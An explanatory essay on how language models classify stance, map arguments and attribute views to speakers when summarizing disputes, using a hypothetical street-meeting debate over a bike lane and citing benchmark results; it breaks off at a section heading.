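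A stance dataset may well record people as supporting something they never said they support. Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators what they could infer about each writer. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate suggests opposition to Donald Trump without mentioning him. They also told annotators to treat people who only passed on someone else's view as sharing it, so a resident who said "My neighbour thinks the lane is a waste of money" would count as an opponent of the lane. This may be acceptable for estimating opinion across thousands of tweets, but in the minutes of a meeting it would misattribute the neighbour's view to the resident. A perfect score on such a dataset would therefore not prove that a model sticks to stated positions.

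### Tone and agreement

A text's sentiment, its positive or negative tone, often differs from its stance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs, describes a dejected progressive who backs Joe Biden as the least bad option.

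Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone can identify a speaker's stance. They gave a hypothetical system the correct sentiment of every tweet and let it choose, for each target, whether positive tweets counted as "for" or "against". It scored 53 out of 100, while a simple classifier using sequences of words and letters scored 58.

A speaker's tone does not always match their side, especially when they oppose a proposal. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, found that 80 percent of supportive comments contained more positive than negative words, but only 41 percent of opposing comments contained more negative than positive ones. When they replaced positive words in supportive comments with negative near-synonyms, their model's score on those comments fell from 0.74 to 0.67. That model is six years old, but it illustrates the risk of mistaking tone for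 position, which is greatest in a heated meeting. If Dev shouted, "For heaven's sake, stop dithering and build the wretched thing," he would sound furious but still support the lane.

Whether someone agrees with the previous speaker is also separate from whether they support the claim under debate. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange about the claim "Parents should check their children's homework." One person calls it shameless to hand parents the teacher's job. Another replies that it is shameless to have a child and expect the teacher to raise it. The second person is angry and disagrees with the first, but supports the claim. The paper's own model relied on the emotional wording and misclassified the reply as "against".

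*MMDS-Bench* (2026) treats this relation between messages as a separate task, using labels such as "agree", "disagree", "elaborates" and "query" to describe how a reply relates to the message before it. If Carla told Ben, "She never said that," the right label would be "disagree", but her stance toward the lane would still be neutral. A program that assumed everyone who disagrees with Ben is on the other side would wrongly count her as an opponent.

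### The datasets

Allaway and McKeown built VAST from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates, without reply threads. Conversational datasets include the earlier messages too. *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Conversational Stance Detection* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MT-CSD, collected from Reddit. *MT2-CSD* (Niu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) enlarged that dataset and added a new kind of target, the opinion in the post that opens a thread. *C-MTCSD* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and Ding and colleagues' ZS-CSD both use data from the Chinese platform Weibo.

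| Dataset | Source | Examples | Targets | Longest threads | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAST | *New York Times* comments | 23,525 | 5,634 topics | No threads | Neutral |
| MT-CSD | Reddit | 15,876 | Bitcoin, Tesla, SpaceX, Biden, Trump | 8 messages | None |
| MT2-CSD | Reddit | 24,457 | The same five, plus opening posts | 8 messages | None |
| C-MTCSD | Weibo | 24,264 | Five, including the iPhone 15 and pre-made meals | 6 messages | None |
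| ZS-CSD | Weibo | 17,063 | 113 noun phrases and 167 claims | 6 or more messages | Neutral |

The first two labels are always for and against, but the third varies in both name and meaning. VAST's annotators chose "neutral" only 350 times, so Allaway and McKeown created nearly 4,000 more examples by pairing comments with unrelated topics, such as a comment about medical websites with the topic "home schoolers". Recognizing that a comment about websites takes no position on home schooling is much easier than recognizing that Carla has thought about the lane and not made up her mind. ZS-CSD's neutral label covers both situations.

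### How macro-F1 works

Researchers usually report macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. They first calculate an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of texts that correctly received the label, FP is the number that incorrectly received it, and FN is the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores.

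Suppose a meeting produces ten remarks: five for the lane, four against it, and a neutral one from Carla. A program labels Carla's remark "against" and the other nine correctly.

- For: 10 / (10 + 0 + 0) = 1.00
- Against: 8 / (8 + 1 + 0) = 0.89
- Neutral: 0 / (0 + 0 + 1) = 0
- Macro-F1: (1.00 + 0.89 + 0) / 3 = 0.63

The program's accuracy is 90 percent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.63 because it failed on the one neutral speaker.

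Many papers, including the tweet study and the papers that introduced C-MTCSD and MT2-CSD, average only the "for" and "against" scores. On that measure the same program would score 0.94. The false "against" lowers this two-label average, but correct neutral labels don't count toward it, so its figures are not comparable with three-label macro-F1.

### What current models get right

Li and colleagues tested five systems on all 2,584 items in the ZS-CSD test set. Four are general-purpose LLMs, and the fifth, TypeSafe AI's Jev, specializes in choosing from a fixed list of options. Scores below are out of 100.

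| Model | Macro-F1 | For | Against | Neutral | Times it confused "for" and "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 73.6 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 58.7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 101 |
| Jev | 58.4 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.9 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 53.2 | 42.5 | 55.6 | 61.4 | 462 |

When Ding and colleagues released the dataset in 2025, their best model scored 43.8. Putting someone on the opposite side is perhaps the worst stance error a summarizer can make. GPT-5.6 did this in just over 1 percent of cases and Jev in 14 percent, although Jev almost matched GPT-5.6 on VAST's single comments. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev has trouble working out how replies relate to one another.

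All five systems did worse when the target was a full claim rather than a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's macro-F1 fell from 78.0 to 70.7 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 76.2 to 70.1. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because claims often contain negations or conditions. People at a meeting are more likely to argue over a claim like "The council should build the lane even if the clinic loses its disabled bays" than a noun phrase like "the bike lane."

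Long threads seem to lower models' scores less than they used to. On C-MTCSD's iPhone conversations, Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4's two-label score dropped from 69 in the shortest threads to 41 in the longest. On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6's macro-F1 fell from 79.7 on threads with two messages to 68.2 on those with six or more, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 74.8 to 70.1.

### Neutral speakers

GPT-5.6 did far worse on "neutral" than on the other two labels. It could have been assigning sides to people who took none, or calling people neutral who had taken a side. Li and colleagues count these two errors together, but it is possible to separate them using the size of the neutral group. Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All or None*, report that 36.07 percent of the test items are neutral, which is 932 items. GPT-5.6 made 620 errors involving the neutral label, so its neutral score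 means that

0.5867 = 2TP / (2TP + 620)

and TP is 440. The model therefore assigned a side to the other 492 neutral items. The remaining 128 errors are people with a side whom it called neutral. The same calculation works for the other systems.

| Model | Assigned a side to a neutral item | Called an item with a side neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 492 of 932 (53%) | 128 of 1,652 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 391 (42%) | 218 (13%) |
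| Jev | 426 (46%) | 276 (17%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 366 (39%) | 345 (21%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 190 (20%) | 613 (37%) |

The most accurate model on this test assigned a side to more than half of the neutral items, and these cases made up three quarters of its errors. A summary that says "Carla leans against" when Carla has taken no side makes the same kind of mistake. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tended toward the opposite error, more often reporting that a committed speaker had no view.

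Older models also tended to overuse "neutral". In Ding and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 scored 28.0 on "for", 38.9 on "against" and 53.8 on "neutral". They suspected that its original training data or its safety training had biased it toward neutral answers. GPT-5.6 scores about 55 points higher on "for" and 41 higher on "against", but only 5 higher on "neutral". The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that models have become much better at telling the sides apart but hardly better at recognizing when someone hasn't taken a side.

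Two published errors show how this happens. In one, from Ding and colleagues, people discuss disgust toward babies with an extra Y chromosome. Someone asks why a couple would go ahead with such a pregnancy, and another person explains that some people love their children regardless of their health. The annotators judged the explanation neutral, but the model classified it as opposing the disgust. In the other, from Xiang and colleagues, someone asks whether Tesla offers a simpler cruise control that makes fewer errors. Every method they tried labelled the question "against" Tesla. Carla's request for a traffic count could easily be misread as taking a side too.

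These figures probably don't carry over directly to summaries. ZS-CSD's neutral label includes remarks unrelated to the target, so some of the 492 people may have been talking about something else. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in all four LLMs, and they gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 items at a time and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25. A model that reasons about one speaker at a time might do better, but reasoning may not be enough. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), models predicted how particular people would answer an American election survey. For every person, the model missed a larger share of the neutral answers than of any other kind.

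### A method built for conversations

A model can use the whole conversation to interpret a reply, but much of that conversation may be irrelevant. Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the messages in ZS-CSD, and it classified 57 percent of them as irrelevant to the target. In 14 of 29 comparisons, smaller models were less accurate with the full conversation than with the last message alone. The researchers' method, TamGraph, adds earlier messages one at a time and keeps only those that make the model more certain.

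1. The model sees only the target, "the bike lane", and Asha's reply. It gives each label a probability p, and TamGraph calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ p log p. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 1.03. If the entropy is 0.6 or less, TamGraph accepts the most probable label and stops.
2. If the model is less certain than that, TamGraph goes back to the message Asha was answering. The model extracts the statements in it that concern the target, here "Asha wants to kill the lane".
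3. The model labels how the statements in the two messages relate, for example as support, opposition or a question. Asha's reply opposes Ben's statement. TamGraph stores the statements and the links between them as a graph.
4. TamGraph rewrites the graph as text, and the model predicts the label again. If the entropy has not risen, the earlier message stays in the graph. Otherwise TamGraph drops it.
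5. TamGraph continues back along the chain of replies until the entropy is low enough or no messages remain. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, for instance, give an entropy of about 0.52, which is low enough to stop.

The model Qwen2.5-14B scored a macro-F1 of 49.4 on MT-CSD when given the full conversation, and 57.1 with TamGraph. On ZS-CSD, TamGraph raised the model's score less, from 44.0 to 46.6, still far below GPT-5.6's score without TamGraph. Xiang and colleagues tested TamGraph only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so it may not help the strongest models.

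The method can also fail in a quarrel because entropy measures how confident a model is, not whether it is right. Ben's sentence might make the model more certain that Asha opposes the lane. TamGraph would then keep his sentence and might stop before reaching Asha's own statement that she is not against the lane. In the MT-CSD tests, going back through the thread turned a correct label into a wrong one in under 3 percent of cases. The researchers did not separately test threads in which one person misstates another's view.

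### What three labels cannot hold

Even a perfect classifier would lose part of what people said at the street meeting. Dev supports the lane if it comes with loading hours, but he would get the same label, "for", as someone who wants the lane whatever happens to deliveries. Splitting the target into "the lane with loading hours" and "the lane without loading hours" helps, because Dev is for the first and has not said where he stands on the second. But someone has to notice the condition before writing those targets, and most stance datasets fix the target in advance.

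People can also support a goal but reject the means. Suppose another resident says, "I want children to be able to cycle to school, but this lane would push them into the path of delivery vans." That person is for safer cycling and against the lane, and a summary that gives only one of these labels makes them sound either happy with the plan or hostile to cyclists. VAST includes a similar comment, which is for a "living wage" and against "restaurant owners". Allaway and McKeown's model was right 55 percent of the time on comments with opposite stances toward different topics, compared with 73 percent on the rest. Even if both labels were correct, a reader would not learn why the resident objects.

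Carla's suspended judgment is the hardest to represent. Mohammad and colleagues originally had annotators use separate labels for tweets whose writer was neutral and tweets that gave no clue to the writer's stance. Annotators marked fewer than 1 percent of tweets as neutral, so the researchers merged the two labels. Merging them made sense for tweets about abortion and Hillary Clinton, because most of the writers had firm opinions. At a meeting about a plan that people are still learning about, several people may be undecided, like Carla, and the merged label would not distinguish them from people who never mentioned the lane.

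Finer scales solve only part of this. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses five points, from entirely positive to entirely negative. Dev might get a 2, which would show that he has a reservation but not that it concerns loading hours. Carla would get a 3, as would someone who found the lane's advantages and disadvantages equal. Some schemes add a "query" label for people who ask about a target without taking a position. That would suit a resident who asked how wide the lane will be, but Carla did more than ask a question. Instead of picking a label, a summarizer can write, "Carla neither supports nor opposes the lane until she sees a traffic count."

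## Finding each speaker's reasons without adding premises

The council can't learn from a stance label why Asha wants the disabled bays kept. To report reasons, a summarizer has to work out which remarks support or attack which others, a task researchers call argument mining. People often leave out part of their reasoning, so whoever reconstructs it can easily add something the speaker doesn't believe.

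### Mapping the street meeting

*ArgBench* (2026), a set of argumentation tests for LLMs, describes the usual steps for finding arguments in a text. A program splits the text into units that have a role in an argument and classifies each one, for example as a claim or a premise (a reason offered for a claim). It then identifies which units belong together and whether one supports or attacks the other. In a dispute, it also has to record which speaker each unit belongs to.

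| Unit | Whose it is | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not against the bike lane" | Asha | Denies a view |
| "I am against losing the disabled bays outside the clinic" | Asha | Claim, with no reason given |
| "Asha wants to kill the lane" | Ben | Claim that Ben bases on Asha's second sentence and that conflicts with her first |
| "I neither support it nor oppose it until I see a traffic count" | Carla | Suspends judgment |
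| "Shopkeepers only care about parking" | Unnamed people, quoted by Dev | Claim that Dev repeats without asserting it |
| "I never said that" | Dev | Disowns the remark |
| "I back the lane if we get loading hours" | Dev | Claim with a condition |

This map contains hardly any premises. Only Ben draws a conclusion, and he bases it on Asha's words. A program that looks for a reason behind every claim may split Dev's last sentence at "if" and treat "we get loading hours" as a premise. Its summary would then describe Dev as backing the lane because it comes with loading hours, although he is still asking for them.

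*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that even small errors in where a unit begins or ends substantially lowered the system's scores on every task, partly because the scoring requires an exact match. A stray "so" at the start of a unit would do no harm in a summary, but cutting Dev's statement off at "if" would change his position.

Another approach labels every pair of sentences "support", "attack" or "neither" without sorting them into claims and premises. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) applies it to European Parliament debates, allowing each argument to support or attack only earlier ones. A text with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the seven sentences of the street meeting make 21 and a 200-sentence meeting makes 19,900. If a model wrongly linked 1 percent of those 19,900 pairs, the map would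 contain 199 false links. On 481 pairs labelled by three people with expertise in EU politics, large reasoning models given no examples did better than smaller models trained for the task on other data.

Speakers rarely attack their own arguments, which gives a rough way to check a map. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of estimating a model's confidence in each relation. Both accept relation x only if

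p(x) > p(y) + p(z)

where y and z are the other two options. When the researchers relied on prompting alone, 17.75 percent of the attacks were between two arguments by the same speaker, and 14.93 percent of the supports linked different speakers. When they also used the probabilities the model gave to its output tokens, those figures fell to 7.17 and 1.08 percent. Some of these links may be genuine, since people do concede points and agree with opponents. But the prompted model often relied on similar wording, which could lead it to treat Asha's "I am against losing the disabled bays" as an attack on her own "I am not against the bike lane".

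*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites earlier evaluations showing that models can also attach an argument to the wrong claim or miss implicit criticism. Mining arguments from conversation is even harder. In a competition on this task, Binder, Anikina and colleagues (2024), in *DFKI-MLST at DialAM-2024 Shared Task*, had the best overall result, with an F1 of 67 out of 100 on complete maps but only 48 on the units that were related.

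### When a speaker repeats someone else's claim

People often report what others said to support their own claims. In *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020) give the example "Environmental scientists proved that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%." The speaker is asserting the figure and mentions the scientists to strengthen it, so a program can drop the scientists and keep the speaker's main point. But Jo and colleagues note that people also report speech to disagree with it or distort it.

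A program that handled Dev's words in the same way would go wrong as follows.

1. It marks "People say" as the source and "shopkeepers only care about parking" as the content.
2. It drops the source and records the content as Dev's claim.
3. It discards "I never said that", which on its own makes no point about shopkeepers, parking or the lane.
4. It notices that parking and disabled bays are related, and links the claim to Asha's objection.

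The summary then reads, "Dev agrees with Asha and argues that shopkeepers only care about parking." But Dev denied making that remark, and he never mentioned the bays. Treating "I never said that" as an attack on the claim would also overstate his position, since he denied only that he had said it.

*IAT guidelines and tutorials* (2023), from the University of Dundee's Centre for Argument Technology (ARG-tech), offers a way to avoid this. An annotator divides "Bob, who is an expert, said A" into "Bob, who is an expert", "A" and "Bob said A". For Dev, the annotator would record both "Shopkeepers only care about parking" and "People say shopkeepers only care about parking", and could credit Dev with only the second.

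Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that programs missing this distinction may penalize people for repeating a false claim to correct it. One of its examples is "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate."

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested whether LLMs can tell who in a text is committed to which claims. Given "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers," a model should record that the company presents the phase-out as true and that the writer doesn't say whether it is. The best model reached an F1 of 78.9 when the source was the writer, but no model exceeded 25.3 for sources mentioned in the text, such as Trurit. Of the best system's 326 errors, the largest group (123) concerned the source, and often the model had attributed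 to the writer a view the writer was only reporting.

Those scores probably overstate the problem for summaries. A model got credit only if it matched the source, the exact event word and the label, and the dataset defines events in a complicated way. The models, which included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also nearly two years old. But confusing the writer with the source is the same mistake as crediting Dev with the remark about shopkeepers.

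### Choosing an unstated premise

An argument that leaves a premise unstated is called an enthymeme. Suppose Asha says the council should keep the parking bays because "the clinic has no other step-free entrance." Her conclusion doesn't strictly follow from that fact. An analyst who wants a complete argument has to add a premise connecting the entrance to what the council should do about parking, and several different premises would work.

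*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) defines a commitment as something the speaker took for granted and cannot take back without becoming inconsistent. This suggests that a summarizer should supply a premise only if denying it would make the speaker's own argument inconsistent or pointless. If several premises pass this test, the summarizer should use the weakest.

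| Candidate premise | Could Asha deny it? |
|---|---|
| The street has no room for both the lane and the bays | Yes, she may think a narrower lane would fit |
| Parking matters more than cyclists' safety | Yes, she may want both |
| Nobody should ever remove a disabled bay | Yes, she may not mind losing bays elsewhere |
| Disabled patients drive themselves to the clinic | Yes, she may be thinking of patients whose relatives drive them |
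| The lack of another step-free entrance is a reason to keep these bays | No, because her remark would then have no point |

Only the last premise passes, and it adds nothing to what the word "because" already conveys. The summarizer can therefore write, "Asha wants the disabled bays kept because the clinic has no other step-free entrance," without stating the premise. The premise about cyclists' safety would also complete the argument, but including it would portray her as ranking parking above people's lives.

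This rule can leave out useful context. Asha probably believes that some disabled patients arrive by car, and a reader who doesn't know the street might find that helpful. A summarizer can add it as a labelled explanation ("presumably because patients park there"), and a mediator can ask her. Wrongly adding a premise is harder to correct than omitting one, because Asha has to notice the addition before she can reject it, whereas she can supply a missing premise when someone challenges her.

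Some of the data for training and testing these systems encourages them to add claims the speaker didn't state. *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019) found that expert debaters made most of their claims implicitly, so a program that looked only for explicit statements would miss much of what they argued. In *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019), a speech could count as mentioning a claim merely because the speaker's general stance implied it. That makes sense in a formal debate, where a rebuttal has to anticipate the other side's case. At the street meeting, it would attribute all the usual arguments for bike lanes to anyone who supports the lane. Even when annotators only had to find the sentences containing explicit claims, their agreement scores were just 0.55 and 0.46 on two sets of claims, where 1 would be perfect.

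*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, still lists the need to identify unstated premises as one reason argument classification is hard. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), models kept up coherent debates and changed people's minds, but could not show that they understood whether a claim had supporting premises. So if a model fluently attributes a reason to Asha, that is weak evidence that she gave it.

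### Grouping comments under key points

If hundreds of residents write to the council, a map of every argument will be too long for most readers. Key point analysis, which IBM researchers developed, reduces a large set of comments to a short list of claims, each with the number of comments that match it. A program selects or writes candidate key points, scores how well each comment matches each key point, and assigns the comment to those with a high enough score.

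Suppose three comments arrive after the meeting:

- "Keep the disabled bays outside the clinic."
- "Don't remove any parking until the new car park opens."
- "My customers need somewhere to stop for five minutes."

The program might group them as "The lane would take away parking that people need (3 comments)". This omits the location in the first comment and the time limit in the second. The third writer might be happy with a loading bay. If the report then lists this key point under "Reasons to oppose the lane", the council will count three opponents, though none of them said they opposed the lane.

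Logical entailment helps distinguish a summary that loses detail from one that adds views. "Keep the disabled bays outside the clinic" entails "Some parking should stay", so putting the comment under that heading loses information but attributes nothing new to its writer. Dev's "I back the lane if we get loading hours" does not entail "The council should build the lane". Putting his comment under that heading would commit him to supporting the lane even without loading hours, however similar a program scored the two sentences.

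Developers have reason to prefer broad key points, which cover more comments and keep the list short. A more careful report would have a separate entry for "Build the lane if it comes with loading hours" and let readers open the original comments under each heading. The list would be longer, and some entries would have a count of one.

### What makes something a straw man

Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation*, describe a straw man as a change to someone's position, made by misquoting it, misreporting it or taking it out of context, so that it is easier to attack. A speaker commits one when four conditions hold:

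1. The speaker attributes a position to an opponent.
2. On a reasonable reading of their words in context, the opponent did not take that position.
3. The position is easier to attack than the one the opponent did take.
4. The speaker attacks it as though this answered the opponent.

Ben's claim that Asha wants to kill the lane meets the first three conditions. It meets the fourth once he argues that killing the lane would be a disgrace. Other replies may sound similar but differ in important ways.

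| What Ben might say | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Asha wants the clinic's disabled bays kept" | Fair paraphrase | She is committed to it |
| "If those bays stay, there's no room for a lane" | Drawing out a consequence | He makes a claim about the street, which he has to defend, and none about her aims |
| "Asha wants to kill the lane, and that would be a disgrace" | Straw man | He attacks a view she denied |
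| "One resident said cyclists should stay in the park. That's the opposition for you" | Weak man | The resident did say it, but Ben lets the worst argument stand for everyone |
| "Some people here think cyclists deserve to be hit" | Hollow man | Nobody said it |
| "Asha has a plan for fitting both the lane and the bays" | Iron man | He improves on what she said |

The last three names come from the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they point out that a weak man can rest on an accurate account of somebody's argument. A summarizer that quoted only the resident who wants cyclists kept in the park would mislead readers about the opposition, even if every quotation were accurate. Aikin and Casey also consider it a fallacy to improve someone's argument inappropriately. An LLM asked to be charitable might well credit Asha with a plan she never stated, and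 her neighbours could then hold her to it.

A summarizer that writes "Asha opposes the lane" does not usually attack her, so it does not meet the fourth condition and commits no straw man in the strict sense. But it may do more damage than Ben, because his listeners know he disagrees with her, while readers of the minutes have no such warning. A program that detects straw men by looking for unfair attacks would also miss the sentence.

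### How people misstate opponents, and who notices

People are poor at this too, even when they have a reason to try. In *The Straw Man Effect* (2022), Michael Yeomans used an imitation game with incentives, in which partisans on both sides of the American debate over ObamaCare, the 2010 health care law, described the most common arguments for and against it. They had limited success at reproducing the other side's case or at telling genuine arguments from imitations. Politically sophisticated people described their own side better, but not their opponents'. The imitations also tended to be less extreme than the real arguments, so a checker that looks only for exaggeration would miss summaries that make a view sound milder than it is.

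Readers are better at judging whether a restatement is accurate when they can see the original. Younis showed 81 people short exchanges in which Speaker A recommended a charity and Speaker B restated A's case. On a seven-point accuracy scale, they rated distorted versions 2.54 on average and faithful ones 4.88. In the main experiments, 600 other people read six exchanges each. Speaker B restated A's arguments accurately, misrepresented them or did not restate them. In every version, B then gave the same argument for another charity. When B misrepresented A, people rated B almost 0.4 points less trustworthy and the reply about 0.7 points less reasonable. Misrepresentation made no significant difference to how persuasive they found B or which charity they chose.

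This is only mildly encouraging for people who read summaries, because Younis's readers had A's words directly above B's version and the topic was calmer than most neighbourhood disputes. Younis also describes an earlier experiment by George Bizer and colleagues, in which a straw man made a fictitious candidate more appealing to participants who thought the election was in a distant state, but had no effect on those who thought it was in their own. A councillor from the other end of town may resemble the first group.

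Wording affects whether people accept a distortion. Schumann and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments in French, asking whether replies containing a straw man seemed proportionate and coherent, and whether participants agreed with the speaker. Participants accepted straw men more readily when they

- distorted a supporting argument and left the speaker's main position alone
- simply followed the previous sentence, without *puisque* ("since"), a connective that presents what comes next as the opponent's view
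- stayed close to the speaker's explicit words.

For example, when one speaker said that having a child means a lot of financial charges, participants were more likely to accept "financial ruin" as a restatement than "it is only about the money", which changes the wording more. If this holds for summaries, the distortions readers miss will tend to be small. "Asha is against losing the parking outside the clinic" changes one noun phrase and sounds like her, but it presents her as defending ordinary car parking, which she never mentioned. The result for *puisque* suggests that naming the source may make readers more wary, which is another reason to write "Ben says that Asha wants to kill the lane" when reporting his claim.

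Even the person misrepresented may not notice. Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the Victim* that people who have forgotten part of their reasoning, or never fully worked it out, can come to accept a straw man of their own view. If Asha has only a vague sense that the plan is unfair to patients, a confidently worded summary might persuade her that she was against the lane all along.

LLMs have improved at spotting fallacies, but there is less evidence about straw men. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) had GPT and LLaMA models consider possible counterarguments, explanations and goals before classifying an argument. Across 29 types of fallacy, this raised F1 by up to 0.60 for models without task-specific training, though Jeong and colleagues still call accurate detection a significant challenge. Inferring goals is risky in a dispute,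 because a model that guesses Asha's motive may make the same mistake as Ben.

Unlike many fallacies, a straw man usually can't be identified from the argument alone. If Ben says, "So Asha wants to kill the lane," his remark could be fair or distorted, depending on what Asha said. To judge it, a model has to find what she said about the lane and check whether Ben's version follows from it. A detector that sees only one remark at a time can't do that, however well it reasons.

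## Crediting words and views to the right speaker

A summarizer can correctly identify every view and reason at the street meeting and still put some of them under the wrong name. Attribution means naming a person as the source of each statement or view in a summary. It can go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of error can miss another.

| Error | What goes wrong | In a summary of the street meeting |
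|---|---|---|
| Swapped speakers | Someone said it, but not the person named | "Carla backs the lane if it comes with loading hours" |
| Merged speakers | One sentence covers several people but isn't true of each | "Asha and Carla are undecided about the lane" |
| Invented statement | Nobody said it, and nothing in the conversation suggests it | "Ben offered to survey the residents" |
| Contextual inference | Nobody said it, but the conversation makes it plausible | "Dev needs loading hours for deliveries to his shop" |
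| Changed meaning | The person said something similar with a different sense | "Carla refuses to discuss the lane before a traffic count" |
| Lost qualifier | The summary leaves out a condition, limit or hedge | "Dev backs the lane" |
| Claim restated as fact | The summary keeps the claim and drops the person who made it | "Asha wants to kill the lane" |

Someone checking a sentence can tell these errors apart with four questions.

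1. Did anyone say this? If not, it is a contextual inference when something in the transcript suggests it, and an invented statement when nothing does.
2. Did the person named say it? If the sentence names several people, it has to be true of each one separately.
3. Does it mean what that person meant, with the same conditions and the same degree of certainty?
4. Can a reader tell that it is that person's claim?

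The second question still allows a summary to group people. "Neither Asha nor Carla has come out against the lane" is accurate because it holds for both of them. "Asha and Carla are undecided" is true of Carla, but Asha never said whether she had made up her mind.

A contextual inference can be an attribution error even if it is true. Dev may well keep a shop, but a reader will take the sentence about his deliveries as something he told the meeting, and his neighbours may start treating his support as self-interest.

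Some of these errors use only words from the transcript. "Dev backs the lane" consists of his name and his own words with a changed verb ending, and the sentence about Asha repeats Ben's almost word for word. A program that only looked for matching words would accept both sentences.

### Error rates in summaries of conversations

*DIAL-SUMMER* counts most of these errors. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with 4 to 20 turns. They told the model to be faithful to the conversation and leave out its own thoughts. Two experienced annotators then checked every summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled their disagreements.

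The researchers found at least one hallucination error, meaning a misreport of the conversation rather than an omission, in 70.3 percent of the summaries. In 62 percent, the model misreported the content of a turn, for example by changing its meaning or adding something nobody said. In 24 percent, it swapped the speakers or put turns in the wrong order, so at most 24 percent had swapped speakers. The researchers counted claims restated as fact separately and found them in 20.8 percent.

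These rates are per summary, which makes the problem look larger than per-sentence rates would. The summaries averaged just over four sentences, and most kinds of error, when they occurred, affected only one sentence. The annotators were also fairly strict about what counted as a changed meaning.

On the other hand, telling the speakers apart should have been very easy. Every conversation had two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who took turns. The human asked for recipes and the assistant suggested them. Even so, summaries sometimes credited the assistant with the human's words. The street meeting has four speakers with similar roles, so a model has more chances to confuse them. Stronger models than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, may make fewer mistakes, but these figures can't show how many fewer.

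The annotators looked for summaries that made assumptions about a speaker's identity, such as gender or race, and found none. The researchers think this is partly because the generic labels gave the model no clues about identity, since they had noticed such errors in another set of dialogues. People at a real meeting have names and accents, and some mention details such as loading hours, all of which could lead a model to make assumptions about who they are.

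Putting turns in the wrong order can change what a person appears to have done. In one conversation, someone asked an assistant for fun morning shows, received three suggestions and then explained that they had meant talk shows. The summary put the explanation first, so the assistant seemed to have ignored the request. At the street meeting, Asha spoke before Ben. If a summary read "After Ben accused her of wanting to kill the lane, Asha said she was not against it," her opening statement would look like a retreat under pressure.

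The figure for claims restated as fact includes some cases that would hardly matter in a dispute. For example, a summary that says the assistant "began looking up a recipe" counts as an error, because the assistant only said it was doing so. *DIAL-SUMMER* treats this category as a matter of judgement, acceptable when little is at stake. More is at stake in an argument, because a claim that one side regards as obvious is often what the other side disputes.

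Claims restated as fact clustered at the beginning of the summary, where the model described why the person was asking, and additions clustered at the end. Swapped speakers and changed meanings mostly appeared in the middle, so anyone who checks only the opening and closing lines will probably miss them.

The researchers also asked other language models to find the errors. They scored these LLM judges by balanced accuracy:

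balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of flawed summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed)

A judge that passes everything scores 50, and so does one that guesses at random.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped speakers | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Invented statement | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Explanation added from outside the conversation | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 |
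| Claim restated as fact | 78.0 | 56.8 |

A judge that scores 71 can still flag more sound summaries than flawed ones. It could earn that score by catching 60 percent of flawed summaries and passing 82 percent of sound ones. If 10 summaries in 100 had swapped speakers, it would flag 6 of them and about 16 sound ones. On changed meanings, both models did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that the judges accepted more rewording than the annotators did. If so, some of the gap reflects different standards. Both models are more than a year old.

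The scheme has no separate category for a lost qualifier. "Dev backs the lane" could count as a changed meaning or as missed content, which covers any omitted detail. One of the paper's examples is a recipe summary that leaves out the potato salad. The annotators found missed content in 73.4 percent of summaries, but that figure can't show how often a summarizer drops a condition that someone's support depends on.

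### Plausible additions

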